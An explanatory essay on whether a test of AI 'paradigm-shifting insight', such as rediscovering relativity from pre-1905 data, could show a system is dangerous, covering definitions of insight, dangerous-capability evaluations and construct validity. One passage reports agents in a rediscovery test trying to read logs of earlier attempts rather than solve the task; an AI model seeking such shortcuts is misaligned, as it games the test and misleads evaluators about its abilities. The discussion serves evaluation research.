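# Can a Breakthrough Score Show That an AI System Is Dangerous?

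## The claim and the steps from a score to a danger

A breakthrough score is a number that is meant to measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to produce paradigm-shifting insight. Such an insight replaces the framework a field uses to pose and answer its questions, rather than extending it. Einstein's relativity is the usual example. Researchers have proposed several tests of this ability since 2025, some out of interest in what AI could do for science and some out of concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence in every domain. These proposals could easily lead to the stronger claim that a test can show that an AI system is capable of paradigm-shifting insight, and that a high score shows that the system is dangerous.

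Searches of the web, news and preprints in October 2026 found no established evaluation called a "transcendent insight" score, so anyone who cites such a score would have to say which test produced it. Four kinds of existing test come close. Rediscovery tests check whether an AI system can make a famous discovery by itself when given only the knowledge people had before it, as Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld propose in *The Einstein Test* (2025). Prediction tests, such as *The Singularity Gate*, an unfinished draft from 2026, check whether a system can predict the content of surprising findings that appeared only after its training data ended. Open-ended discovery tests grade the explanation a system produces after investigating a research question. Recent examples are *EurekaBench*, by Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026), and *TruthInsightBench* (2026). Novelty ratings grade how original an answer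 is, using either a formula, as in *InsightEval* (2025), or the opinion of experts or another AI model, as in *DeepResearchGym* (2025).

### Models, benchmarks, evaluations and thresholds

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes answers by making that prediction repeatedly. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), scientists long saw such programs as mere text predictors, prone to basic errors in mathematics, but newer models also learn by trial and error. Developers call a model an agent when they give it tools and let it work through many steps on its own. Several of the tests above grade agents.

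A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Chatbots that scored above 90% on popular tests therefore did much worse on this one when it appeared, although their abilities had not changed. A benchmark score measures performance on the tasks chosen for the test, and any claim about intelligence or insight goes beyond that.

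A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would make a specified severe harm easier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that benchmarks usually test whether a model can perform a task, whereas these evaluations have to measure the risk the model adds to the tools a person already has. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself. Only the trial result comes close to a harm, because it concerns what people can carry out rather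 than what they can write down.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. The cut score is the test result at which evaluators declare that a model has crossed the threshold. In a driving test, the threshold is the ability to drive safely, and the cut score is the maximum number of faults allowed. Someone has to show that the number of faults is related to safe driving.

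### The four premises

The inference from a breakthrough score to a danger needs four premises:

1. The score measures paradigm-shifting insight.
2. The insight shown in the test carries over to open problems outside it.
3. Such insight makes a specified harm materially easier.
4. The cut score marks the point at which that happens.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If, for example, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If any premise is false, the breakthrough score is poor evidence of danger, though the system may still be dangerous because of something else it can do.

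The premises also require different kinds of expertise. A careful test designer can do much to support the first premise and something to support the second. Improving the test cannot establish the third, because it concerns pathogens, computer networks or weapons programmes and the obstacles people face in those areas. The fourth requires knowledge of both testing and the relevant area, because it links a test score to a change in the world.

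### An example: special relativity from data before 1905

Suppose a developer trains a model only on text written before 1905, and the model works out special relativity, which Einstein published that year. In this theory, all observers in steady motion measure the same speed of light, but their measurements of time and length differ. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes this experiment as "a kind of scientific Turing test" and leaves the outcome open. Benrimoh and colleagues argue that if a model succeeded, people would be "hard-pressed to dismiss" its capacity for creative thought. What else would have to be true before anyone should restrict the model?

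First, the idea would have to be the model's own. Later knowledge leaks easily into old data. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that a team trained a model on texts from before 1930 and found that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. The question can also contain hints. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against this, yet one of their own sample tasks is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which is a consequence of the theory the machine has to find. Agents also look for shortcuts. When ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, ran a rediscovery test in simulated worlds, agents tried to inspect the logs of earlier attempts when those were visible, instead of working out the rules themselves. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, remove the technical vocabulary from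 landmark discoveries to separate rediscovery from recitation.

Even an honest success might be less than it seems. Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations in 1904, so a model could assemble the right formulas from its sources and still miss Einstein's new account of time. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes a similar distinction for general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions if it were given them, but could not come up with the assumptions itself. The position paper supports this claim with argument rather than measurement, and a clean rediscovery would be strong evidence against it. The argument still gives examiners a reason to check who supplied the assumptions.

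The second premise is that, if the model did have the insight, it could do the same with a problem nobody has solved. In the 1905 test, historians chose a question they knew had an answer, and the examiners could recognise that answer. Neither is true of open research. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. It also reports that the physicist Suvrat Raju finds current models lacking in scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth pursuing, which a test cannot measure if it supplies the question.

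Measured performance can also change sharply when the form of the tasks changes. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, distinguishes two claims that people base on the same leaderboard. The claim that one method beats another needs only a reliable test, but the claim that a system has a capability needs evidence from beyond the test. His most striking case is ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests on which scores fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third, a drop nobody could have predicted from the earlier score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the more general objection that excellent performance on one type of task does not warrant assumptions about broad capacities beyond it. Benrimoh and colleagues seem to accept this, since they add a second phase in which successful systems face present-day problems, first in mathematics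 and physics and then in areas such as politics and biomedicine.

The third premise concerns which harm the model makes easier, and for whom. An insight can remove one obstacle to a harm and leave in place the ones that actually stop people. Relativity, which people associate with nuclear weapons, preceded the first bomb by forty years, and the bomb also required the discoveries of the neutron and of nuclear fission and an enormous industrial programme. CSIS makes a similar point about present systems, noting that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The advocate therefore needs a threat model, which is a stated route from the capability to the harm that names the actor, the steps and the obstacles.

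A serious reply to this demand is that a system able to replace the framework of a science might find a route to harm that no list contains, and that this route might avoid today's obstacles. This is a reason for caution about such systems in general. But it does not establish how likely such a route is, or how high a breakthrough score would have to be before a system could find one, so the fourth premise remains unsupported.

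That premise requires a threshold score. Testing whether a system can rediscover special relativity gives only a single pass or fail. Benrimoh and colleagues say that one rediscovered breakthrough would be remarkable and that five or ten would be extraordinary, probably possible only for an AI "that would provide great utility". Those numbers indicate how useful the AI would be. A threshold for danger would be more like what CSIS calls a gate, the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Novices, trained experts and state programmes start at different distances from any given gate because they have different amounts of money, skill, material and access, so anyone setting a single cutoff score would have to specify which of these actors it applies to.

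Even if all four premises hold, a restriction is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes. A model that can reframe a science might also find new medicines or better defences, and CSIS says evaluations should also measure a capability's value to defenders.

### Who makes which part of the claim

Benrimoh and colleagues come closest to the whole claim. They say that superintelligence could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it and worsen inequality and geopolitical instability, and they call for benchmarks to "detect, evaluate, and regulate" its development. They have a good reason for wanting a test early, because without milestones nobody may know that a system has the potential for superintelligence until it is already superintelligent. But they offer the test as a sign of that potential, not as a danger threshold. They don't connect any test result to the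 harms they name. Those harms depend on who controls a superintelligence and what they do with it, which cannot be learned from a system's rediscovery of relativity.

*The Singularity Gate* uses more dramatic language but makes a narrower claim. Its "singularity" is the point at which AI extends human knowledge better than humans can. According to the draft, failure on its benchmark "falsifies singularity-readiness", while success is necessary but not sufficient for such readiness. It lists other abilities that autonomous science would require, including designing experiments, building instruments and planning projects over years. The draft does not discuss harm or set a passing score on its scale of 0 to 100. So by its own account, a high score does not prove even the second premise.

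The two proposals disagree about what a low score shows. Benrimoh and colleagues hold that a system that fails their test might still become superintelligent, because it might need the far larger body of data that exists today. Both positions could be right, since the tests differ. A regulator who wanted to take reassurance from a low score would still have to choose between them, and the more cautious reading is that a system that fails to reproduce particular discoveries might still make others.

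Other advocates of such tests have different purposes. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2026 having a model with no knowledge after 1911 try to discover general relativity; 张 reports that he meant this as a test of general AI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained in 2025 that the hardest current exams have clear, closed answers and resemble the ones he excelled at as a student. The makers of open-ended tests want scores to rise. Geng and colleagues hope for AI scientists that better support human researchers, and *TruthInsightBench* is meant to help close the gap between running analyses and making discoveries. *The Industrialization of Research* does describe a risk, but the risk is too little insight, because AI systems might produce many incremental results while real paradigm shifts become rarer.

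None of these works supplies the third premise. CSIS describes what would satisfy it and warns that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability". But its examples come from cybersecurity, the life sciences, and nuclear and military systems, and it does not discuss breakthrough scores. Anyone who treats a high score as proof of danger is combining two bodies of work and has to argue that one applies to the other.

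A developer would need less evidence to treat a high score as a reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations sooner, and could wait for their results before deciding on restrictions. The score would have to track something real, and its link to harm would have to be plausible enough to justify the effort of testing. A false alarm would then lead to some extra testing.

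## What counts as a paradigm-shifting insight

To decide whether a score measures paradigm-shifting insight, examiners need a definition precise enough that any two would reach the same verdict on the same answer. Three definitions are available. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in 1962. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden sorted creative thinking into types that many AI researchers have adopted. Benrimoh and colleagues wrote a definition for their test of machines. All three definitions include relativity, but they differ on other discoveries.

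### Three definitions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn described most research as "normal science", in which scientists solve puzzles within a paradigm, the theories, techniques and model solutions that a research community shares. A work that founds a paradigm can "define the legitimate problems and methods of a research field" (Kuhn, quoted in Simply Psychology's *Thomas Kuhn*). When results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, the field may enter a crisis. A revolution occurs if an incompatible new paradigm replaces the old one, in whole or in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), philosophers still dispute what counts as a revolution and whether there has ever been one in the strict sense.

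In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of reaching a new and valuable idea. Combinational creativity produces "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas", such as William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what is possible within the rules of a conceptual space, which is a culturally accepted style of thinking. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of those rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. In her example, chemists could not conceive of benzene as a ring while they assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé changed that assumption and opened up a new area of chemistry.

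Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Transformation is a change in how a person thinks, whether or not anyone else has made the same change. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes the deepest creativity as involving a thought that one "couldn't have thought before", given the conceptual spaces in one's own mind.

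Benrimoh and colleagues define a "creative and disruptive insight" by comparing human knowledge before and after it. Its concepts must be "simply not present in an appreciable form" in earlier writing, and later writing must show that they led to significant changes in human affairs. They exclude discoveries that people made by chance or by exhaustive search (trying every possibility). An insight can come from a group or develop gradually, but it must have a clear date before which the idea was absent, because their test depends on withholding everything that came later.

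Kuhn's definition therefore applies to a field, Boden's to a thinker, and Benrimoh and colleagues' to an idea together with its origin and consequences. People who call an idea "paradigm-shifting" are describing the idea with a term for the change it set off in a field.

### Five hard cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to five cases. Benrimoh and colleagues classify the first four. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions and are open to argument.

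| Case | Kuhn | Boden | Benrimoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | No | Exploration | No: chance |
| Periodic table | Doubtful: no clear rival to replace | Arguably transformation | No: exhaustive search |
| Calculus | Doubtful: older mathematics survived | Transformation, by two people | Yes |
| Quantum theory | Yes | Transformation, in several steps | Yes |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | No | Depends on which rules count | Probably not |

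In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould contaminating a dish had killed the bacteria around it. Penicillin changed medicine, but bacteriologists could describe it in terms they already had, so it did not replace their framework. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude it because it came about by chance, though they allow an insight to start from a chance event as long as it does not end there. Fleming had to recognise that the spoiled dish was worth investigating, so an examiner could argue for including penicillin under that rule.

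Classifying the periodic table as the product of exhaustive search is harder to defend. Dmitri Mendeleev, who published his table in 1869, did not try every arrangement of the sixty or so known elements. He ordered them mainly by atomic weight, departed from that order where chemical behaviour required it, and left gaps for undiscovered elements, three of which chemists found within twenty years. Allowing gaps in a classification looks more like changing the rules than searching within them. The distinction matters for AI because many systems generate and discard very large numbers of candidates, and examiners would have to decide how selective a search must be before it stops being exhaustive.

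Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently. In Boden's terms, the idea was new to both of them, although only one could be first in history. A machine that rediscovered relativity would be like whichever of them came second, so a rediscovery test can show at most that an idea was new to the machine. Calculus also does not easily meet the requirement of a clear date, because Newton worked out his version in the 1660s and left most of it unpublished for decades.

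All three definitions include quantum theory, but it is unclear what a system would have to produce to pass a test on it. Max Planck took the first step in 1900, and the theory reached its mature form only in the mid-1920s, after work by Einstein, Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others. No single paper contained the whole theory. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) reports that Kuhn's critics argue scientific change is often slow rather than swift. If they are right, a test that gives one system one question can detect a contribution to a paradigm shift but not the shift itself.

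Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, in a match it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished commentators because strong human players would hardly have considered it. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf calls it "a straight-A student answer" to a question that the rules of Go had already defined. He thinks an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing Go, and Fortune (2025) reported him still making that comparison in June.

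Under Boden's definition, whether AlphaGo's move was exploration or transformation depends on which rules make up the conceptual space. If they are the rules of Go, the move was exploration, because AlphaGo did not change them. But Boden's spaces are accepted styles of thinking whose rules are usually implicit, and the move broke with the accepted style of human play. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) distinguishes exploration limited by hard constraints from exploration limited only by biases in the search. Human players were free to play the move but habitually did not consider it. AlphaGo may not have shared that habit, since it had trained extensively before the match, so the distinction does not settle how to classify its move. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) concludes that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a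 starting point.

It is especially difficult to set a baseline for judging whether a language model's idea is new to it. Kekulé's contemporaries could say which assumption about carbon he had dropped, but nobody can list what a model trained on a large share of all human writing could or could not have thought before a test.

### Judging an idea before its reception

"Paradigm-shifting" describes how a field later received an idea, but a test has to measure a property that the system or its answer has at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "revolution" an achievement term, meaning that a revolt counts as a revolution only if it succeeds. Similarly, nobody knows on the day of the test whether the field will accept the system's idea.

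Reception also depends on much besides the idea. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, describes how the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift in 1894. Mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because he lacked elite academic credentials and partly because they preferred exact solutions to the approximations that German engineers used. The British eventually accepted the circulation theory they had rejected. An examiner grading Lanchester's idea by its reception would have failed it in the 1890s and passed it some decades later, although Lanchester's ability to produce it had not changed.

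Researchers have tried to measure reception in human science with the CD index, which uses citations to estimate how far a paper disrupts or consolidates earlier work. If later papers cite a study without citing the work it built on, the study has in a sense made that work unnecessary. The index counts the papers that cite only the study, subtracts those that cite both the study and its references, and divides the result by the number of papers that cite either:

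CD = (only the study − both) / (only the study + both + only its references)

If 60 papers cite only the study, 20 cite both the study and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. The index ranges from −1, where every later paper cites both, to 1, where every later paper cites only the study.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that both had become markedly less disruptive over several decades. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty records caused the reported decline. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers cite the same references. In the example above, the 20 papers that cite both would then seem to cite only the study, the 20 that cite only the references would no longer be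 counted, and the index would rise from 0.4 to 80/80 = 1. Holst and colleagues found many entries without references, mostly for papers that did have them, and argued that disruption appeared to fall because the share of such entries fell over time. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude these entries.

Whoever is right about the trend, a single database error can give an ordinary paper the maximum disruption score. The index also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A paper with one citation scores 1 if its own references are not cited by the citing paper or any other. For testing AI, the larger problem is the delay. Park and colleagues counted citations over five years, and a developer deciding whether to restrict a model cannot wait that long.

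The best reply is to restrict the construct (the attribute that the score is meant to measure) to theories that people can check formally. Benrimoh and colleagues do this by limiting their test to physics and mathematics, where examiners can establish that a machine's theory is formally equivalent to the historical one even if it uses different analogies or notation. Physicists already accept special relativity, so the examiners only have to compare content and could pass a system on the day it answers.

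Requiring formal equivalence to a historical answer makes a test possible, but it leaves out discoveries such as Semmelweis's. Benrimoh and colleagues also acknowledge that equivalence would be harder to show in other sciences. Even in physics, an answer can match formally without containing the insight. Zahavy recounts that Einstein's predecessors, such as Henri Poincaré, called the transformed quantity in Lorentz's equations "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself. Examiners would need to require Einstein's claim as well as the equations. A new theory also has no historical answer to compare it with, and although a proof or an experiment can show that the theory is correct, neither can show that it replaces a framework.

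A formal measure might help with new theories. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) represents a science as a network of axioms and rules. Axioms depend on nothing else in the network, and every rule depends, directly or through other rules, on at least one axiom. The paper defines a statement's transformative potential as the number of other statements that depend on it, and proves that the statement with the greatest potential is always an axiom. An axiom beneath a rule always has more dependants than the rule, because the rule and everything that depends on it also depend on the axiom. In Newtonian physics, for instance, the formula for momentum, *p* = *mv*, depends on the assumption that space and time are absolute. When Einstein's axioms replace that assumption, the formula becomes *p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light.

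Examiners could count the affected statements as soon as a system proposed a change, without waiting for anyone to accept it. But the count depends on who draws the network, and it is as high for a foolish change to an axiom as for a brilliant one. Examiners would also have to check that the new theory works. Schapiro and colleagues say that their approach may suit formal subjects best.

### New questions or new axioms

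Even within physics, people disagree about which part of a discovery is the insight. Wolf thinks it is asking a question that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. He bases this partly on his own career. By his own account, he excelled at exams but became a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what he had learned. In his view, Copernicus made a breakthrough because he contradicted everything his education had taught him. Wolf expects current training methods to produce models that behave like obedient students. He would rather test whether models challenge their own training data, pursue bold counterfactuals, generalise from small hints and ask questions that open new lines of research.

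Some historical cases are evidence against the view that the insight lies in the question. Einstein, Lorentz and Poincaré were working on the same puzzles about light and motion, and Planck was one of several physicists trying to explain measurements of heat radiation. In both cases, few of the many people who had the question found the answer. Wolf could respond that Einstein's real question was whether time is absolute, which hardly anyone was asking. That is plausible, but it makes his position difficult to test, because any surprising answer can be rewritten as a question. An examiner would have to decide in advance what counts as the question. A breakthrough that answered a question someone else had already posed in the same terms would then be evidence against Wolf's account of insight. His prediction about training would be wrong if a model trained mainly to give good answers raised,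 without prompting, a question that specialists went on to pursue.

Wolf supported his argument in 2025 by claiming that language models had not generated new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, which already looks out of date. *The Industrialization of Research* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists further mathematical results from AI systems. The geometry result doesn't refute Wolf's main point, since the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed the question, but it shows that a system can make surprising connections without choosing the problem.

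In a paper on the PhilSci Archive, a philosophy of science repository, Zahavy instead places the bottleneck in the choice of axioms. He argues that induction, which finds patterns in data, could not have produced general relativity because the data gave almost no sign that Newton was wrong. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and astronomers explained the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, by an undiscovered planet. Deduction could not have produced the axioms either, because it starts from them. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain a surprising observation. Einstein imagined an observer in free fall who feels no gravity, which led him to the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy argues that language models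 cannot make this step because they have no physical experience, real or simulated, to base it on.

Zahavy's own history of general relativity complicates the claim that axioms were the bottleneck. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had the equivalence principle and had come very close to the right equations. They rejected those equations because they wrongly believed that they did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and the correct theory took two more years. Zahavy treats this period as the kind of search that current AI could perform, but having most of the right principles was not enough for Einstein and Grossmann. The argument also rests on a single, unusual discovery. The case against induction is much weaker for quantum theory, because Planck had precise measurements that existing theory could not explain.

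A text-only system that proposed the equivalence principle from material written before 1907 would refute the claim that language models cannot make that jump. Zahavy's account of the bottleneck would be weakened if models given all of Einstein's principles repeatedly failed to derive general relativity, because that would show that deduction was a serious obstacle too. Researchers could run both experiments, although the first requires a training set free of later physics.

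The choice between Wolf and Zahavy affects how a test should work. On Wolf's view, examiners who ask a system to reconcile gravity with special relativity have removed much of what they wanted to measure, because they have supplied the question. On Zahavy's view, the test is still good as long as they don't supply the equivalence principle. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model the same task, get the same answer and reasonably disagree about whether the model had shown insight.

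### Whether "transcendent" adds anything

Calling an insight "transcendent" does not resolve these disagreements. The term is testable only if whoever uses it says what observation would show that a system lacks such insight. If it means insight that no human could reach, a person who arrived at the system's idea unaided would refute the claim. Rediscovery tests could never support it, because they use ideas that humans have already had.

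"Transcendent" might instead mean that no human can understand the insight. A specialist who could explain the idea would refute that. Until one did, examiners might check the system's predictions or run its proofs through a verification program, but this would show them only that the results were correct, not whether the idea had replaced a framework or was just very complicated. If the author means only that the idea overturns assumptions everybody shared, "transcendent" is a synonym for "paradigm-shifting" and has the same difficulties. If the author rejects all of these readings and offers no other, examiners have nothing to look for, and any score would be compatible with the claim.

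## Construct validity and the evidence that supports it

Even if examiners agree on a definition of paradigm-shifting insight and write a test for it, they still need evidence that high scores come from insight. A good memory, general competence or a question that hints at the answer could also produce high scores. Psychologists have long had this problem with constructs such as intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

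*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies construct validity to AI by separating criteria from constructs. Evaluators can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook, but they have to infer a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. Likewise, the claim that a model is capable of paradigm-shifting insight concerns a construct, and it needs much more support than the claim that the model reproduced three of ten past discoveries, which concerns a criterion.

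### Four accounts of validity

The term dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what test publishers should have to investigate. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained it with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. Researchers can decide between these interpretations with further studies. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and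 with other anxiety tests, and only weakly with social class or career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of such predictions a nomological network, a system of laws that connects constructs to one another and to things people can observe. An advocate of a breakthrough score would have to write this network down. It might include the predictions that high scorers drop mistaken assumptions without a prompt, that their scores hold up when the technical vocabulary changes, and that extra practice in recalling facts barely raises the score. A single failed prediction would not show whether the fault lay in the test or in the theory of insight, but repeated failures would count against the interpretation.

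Other people also have to accept the network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, evidence that satisfies someone who counts repressed hostility as aggression will not satisfy someone who counts only open assault. Wolf looks for insight in the question and Zahavy in the axioms, so the same evidence could convince one of them but not the other.

A test can still become credible if it starts from an imperfect criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and they initially trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why they worked. Cronbach and Meehl regard this as a legitimate way to improve on a poor criterion. A breakthrough test could begin with historians' fallible list of great discoveries and become credible later by predicting results that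 are not on the list.

Forty years later, Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a single judgement about how well all the evidence supports both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. He objected to treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate and interchangeable. He named two main threats to validity: a test may leave out important parts of the construct, as a breakthrough test limited to physics would, or it may measure something irrelevant, such as some test-takers' familiarity with the material. In AI testing, contamination (the presence of answers, or strong hints of them, in the training data) has the second effect. Messick would therefore expect the advocate to rule out contamination and to justify restricting a model on the basis of its score.

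*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes a procedure for checking whether test scores support a proposed interpretation or use. Whoever proposes it lists every inference and assumption between the test answers and the proposed use, then checks each one. Kane holds that people validate interpretations and uses, not tests, and that more ambitious claims need more support. The four premises that lead from a breakthrough score to the conclusion that an AI system is dangerous form an argument of this kind.

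Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler and stricter account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so correlation is not enough. Suppose larger models have both more insight and better memories, but only memory affects the score. The score would then rank models by insight quite well without measuring insight. To meet this standard, the advocate would need to give reasons to think that insight is a real attribute of AI systems, rather than a label for several unrelated skills, and explain how it produces the answers.

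AI researchers have an advantage here because they can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar check for schoolchildren. A rise in a pupil's test score after coaching supports the test's validity if the pupil's intellectual work at school also improves, and counts against it if only the score improves. A developer could train one copy of a model on accounts of how past breakthroughs happened. If its score rose but its work on open problems did not improve, practice would explain the score better than insight would.

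In practice, the dispute mostly affects what people call the score. Under Kane's account, a developer could justify extra testing of high-scoring models even if insight turned out to be several skills. Borsboom and colleagues could accept that use while denying that the score measures insight. The name matters because "this model has paradigm-shifting insight" sounds far more alarming than "this model did well on ten historical problems".

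### Tasks, transcripts, outcomes and consequences

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the construct. Messick wants designers to define the domain's boundaries first, then choose tasks that represent all its important parts. Famous breakthroughs are a poor sample of possible ones because they include only ideas that humans managed to have and later accepted. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable example from mathematics. The writers of a competition that forbids calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses those questions can't predict how a model will cope with larger numbers.

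Examiners can also study the response process, meaning how a test-taker arrives at an answer. If pupils do badly in a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their scores are weak evidence about their mathematical ability. In a breakthrough test, examiners would look for the step where the system abandoned an assumption, and check that it had not taken that step from a hint, a search result or a remembered textbook. Transcripts help but aren't conclusive, because the reasoning a model writes out may not match the computation that produced its answer.

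Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome that people already care about. For a breakthrough score, the obvious outcome is whether high-scoring systems go on to change a field, but such changes are rare and can take decades. Messick accepts that designers sometimes have to do without a criterion study, in which case they must rely more on the other evidence. A quicker criterion, such as specialists' opinions of a system's current research, may be no more trustworthy than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They see no reason to assume that this rating is better than the test it is supposed to check.

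Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence, but a harmful consequence counts against validity only if a flaw in the test caused it. The test is at fault if a developer withholds a useful medical model that scored highly because it had memorised the history of science, but if the score was accurate and the restriction still did more harm than good, the fault lies with the policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would separate the meaning of a score from its use completely, because he considers support for one incompatible with support for the other. His distinction suits the argument about danger, in which the first two premises concern what a breakthrough score means and the other two concern how it is used.

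A rule that restricted high-scoring models would also give developers a reason to obtain low scores, which they could do by testing a model with poor tools or too little time. Benchmarks already have some legal weight. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

### A worked example with two traits and two methods

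The remaining kinds of evidence come from comparing tests with one another. Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different constructs. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix to collect both at once. To build the matrix, researchers measure every trait with every method and correlate all the results (Desai, Truong and colleagues, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026).

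Take insight and general knowledge as the traits, and a rediscovery test and rated ideas as the methods. Each model then receives four scores:

- **Insight by rediscovery:** The model gets only what people knew before a discovery and has to find the missing idea.
- **Knowledge by rediscovery:** The model gets the same kind of material in the same format but has to supply a result that was already standard at the time.
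- **Insight by ratings:** The model proposes a new framework for a field, and specialists rate it.
- **Knowledge by ratings:** The model explains the field's accepted theories, and the same specialists rate the explanation.

Four scores make six pairs. The table gives three patterns that examiners might find after testing 50 models. All the correlations are invented.

| Pair of scores | Shared feature | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
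|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight by rediscovery and by ratings | Trait | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge by rediscovery and by ratings | Trait | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Insight and knowledge, both by rediscovery | Method | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Insight and knowledge, both by ratings | Method | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Insight by rediscovery, knowledge by ratings | Neither | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge by rediscovery, insight by ratings | Neither | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

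Pattern A supports an insight construct. The two insight scores correlate strongly even though they come from different methods, and neither correlates much with knowledge. In Pattern B all four scores correlate with one another, so the simplest explanation is that they reflect general ability. In Pattern C scores correlate only when they come from the same method. A model that does well on one rediscovery task does well on the other, whether or not the task requires insight.

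The correlation between the two insight scores is higher in Pattern B (0.80) than in Pattern A (0.70). An advocate who published only that correlation would seem to have better evidence in Pattern B, even though the other five rows show that the test fails to isolate insight there.

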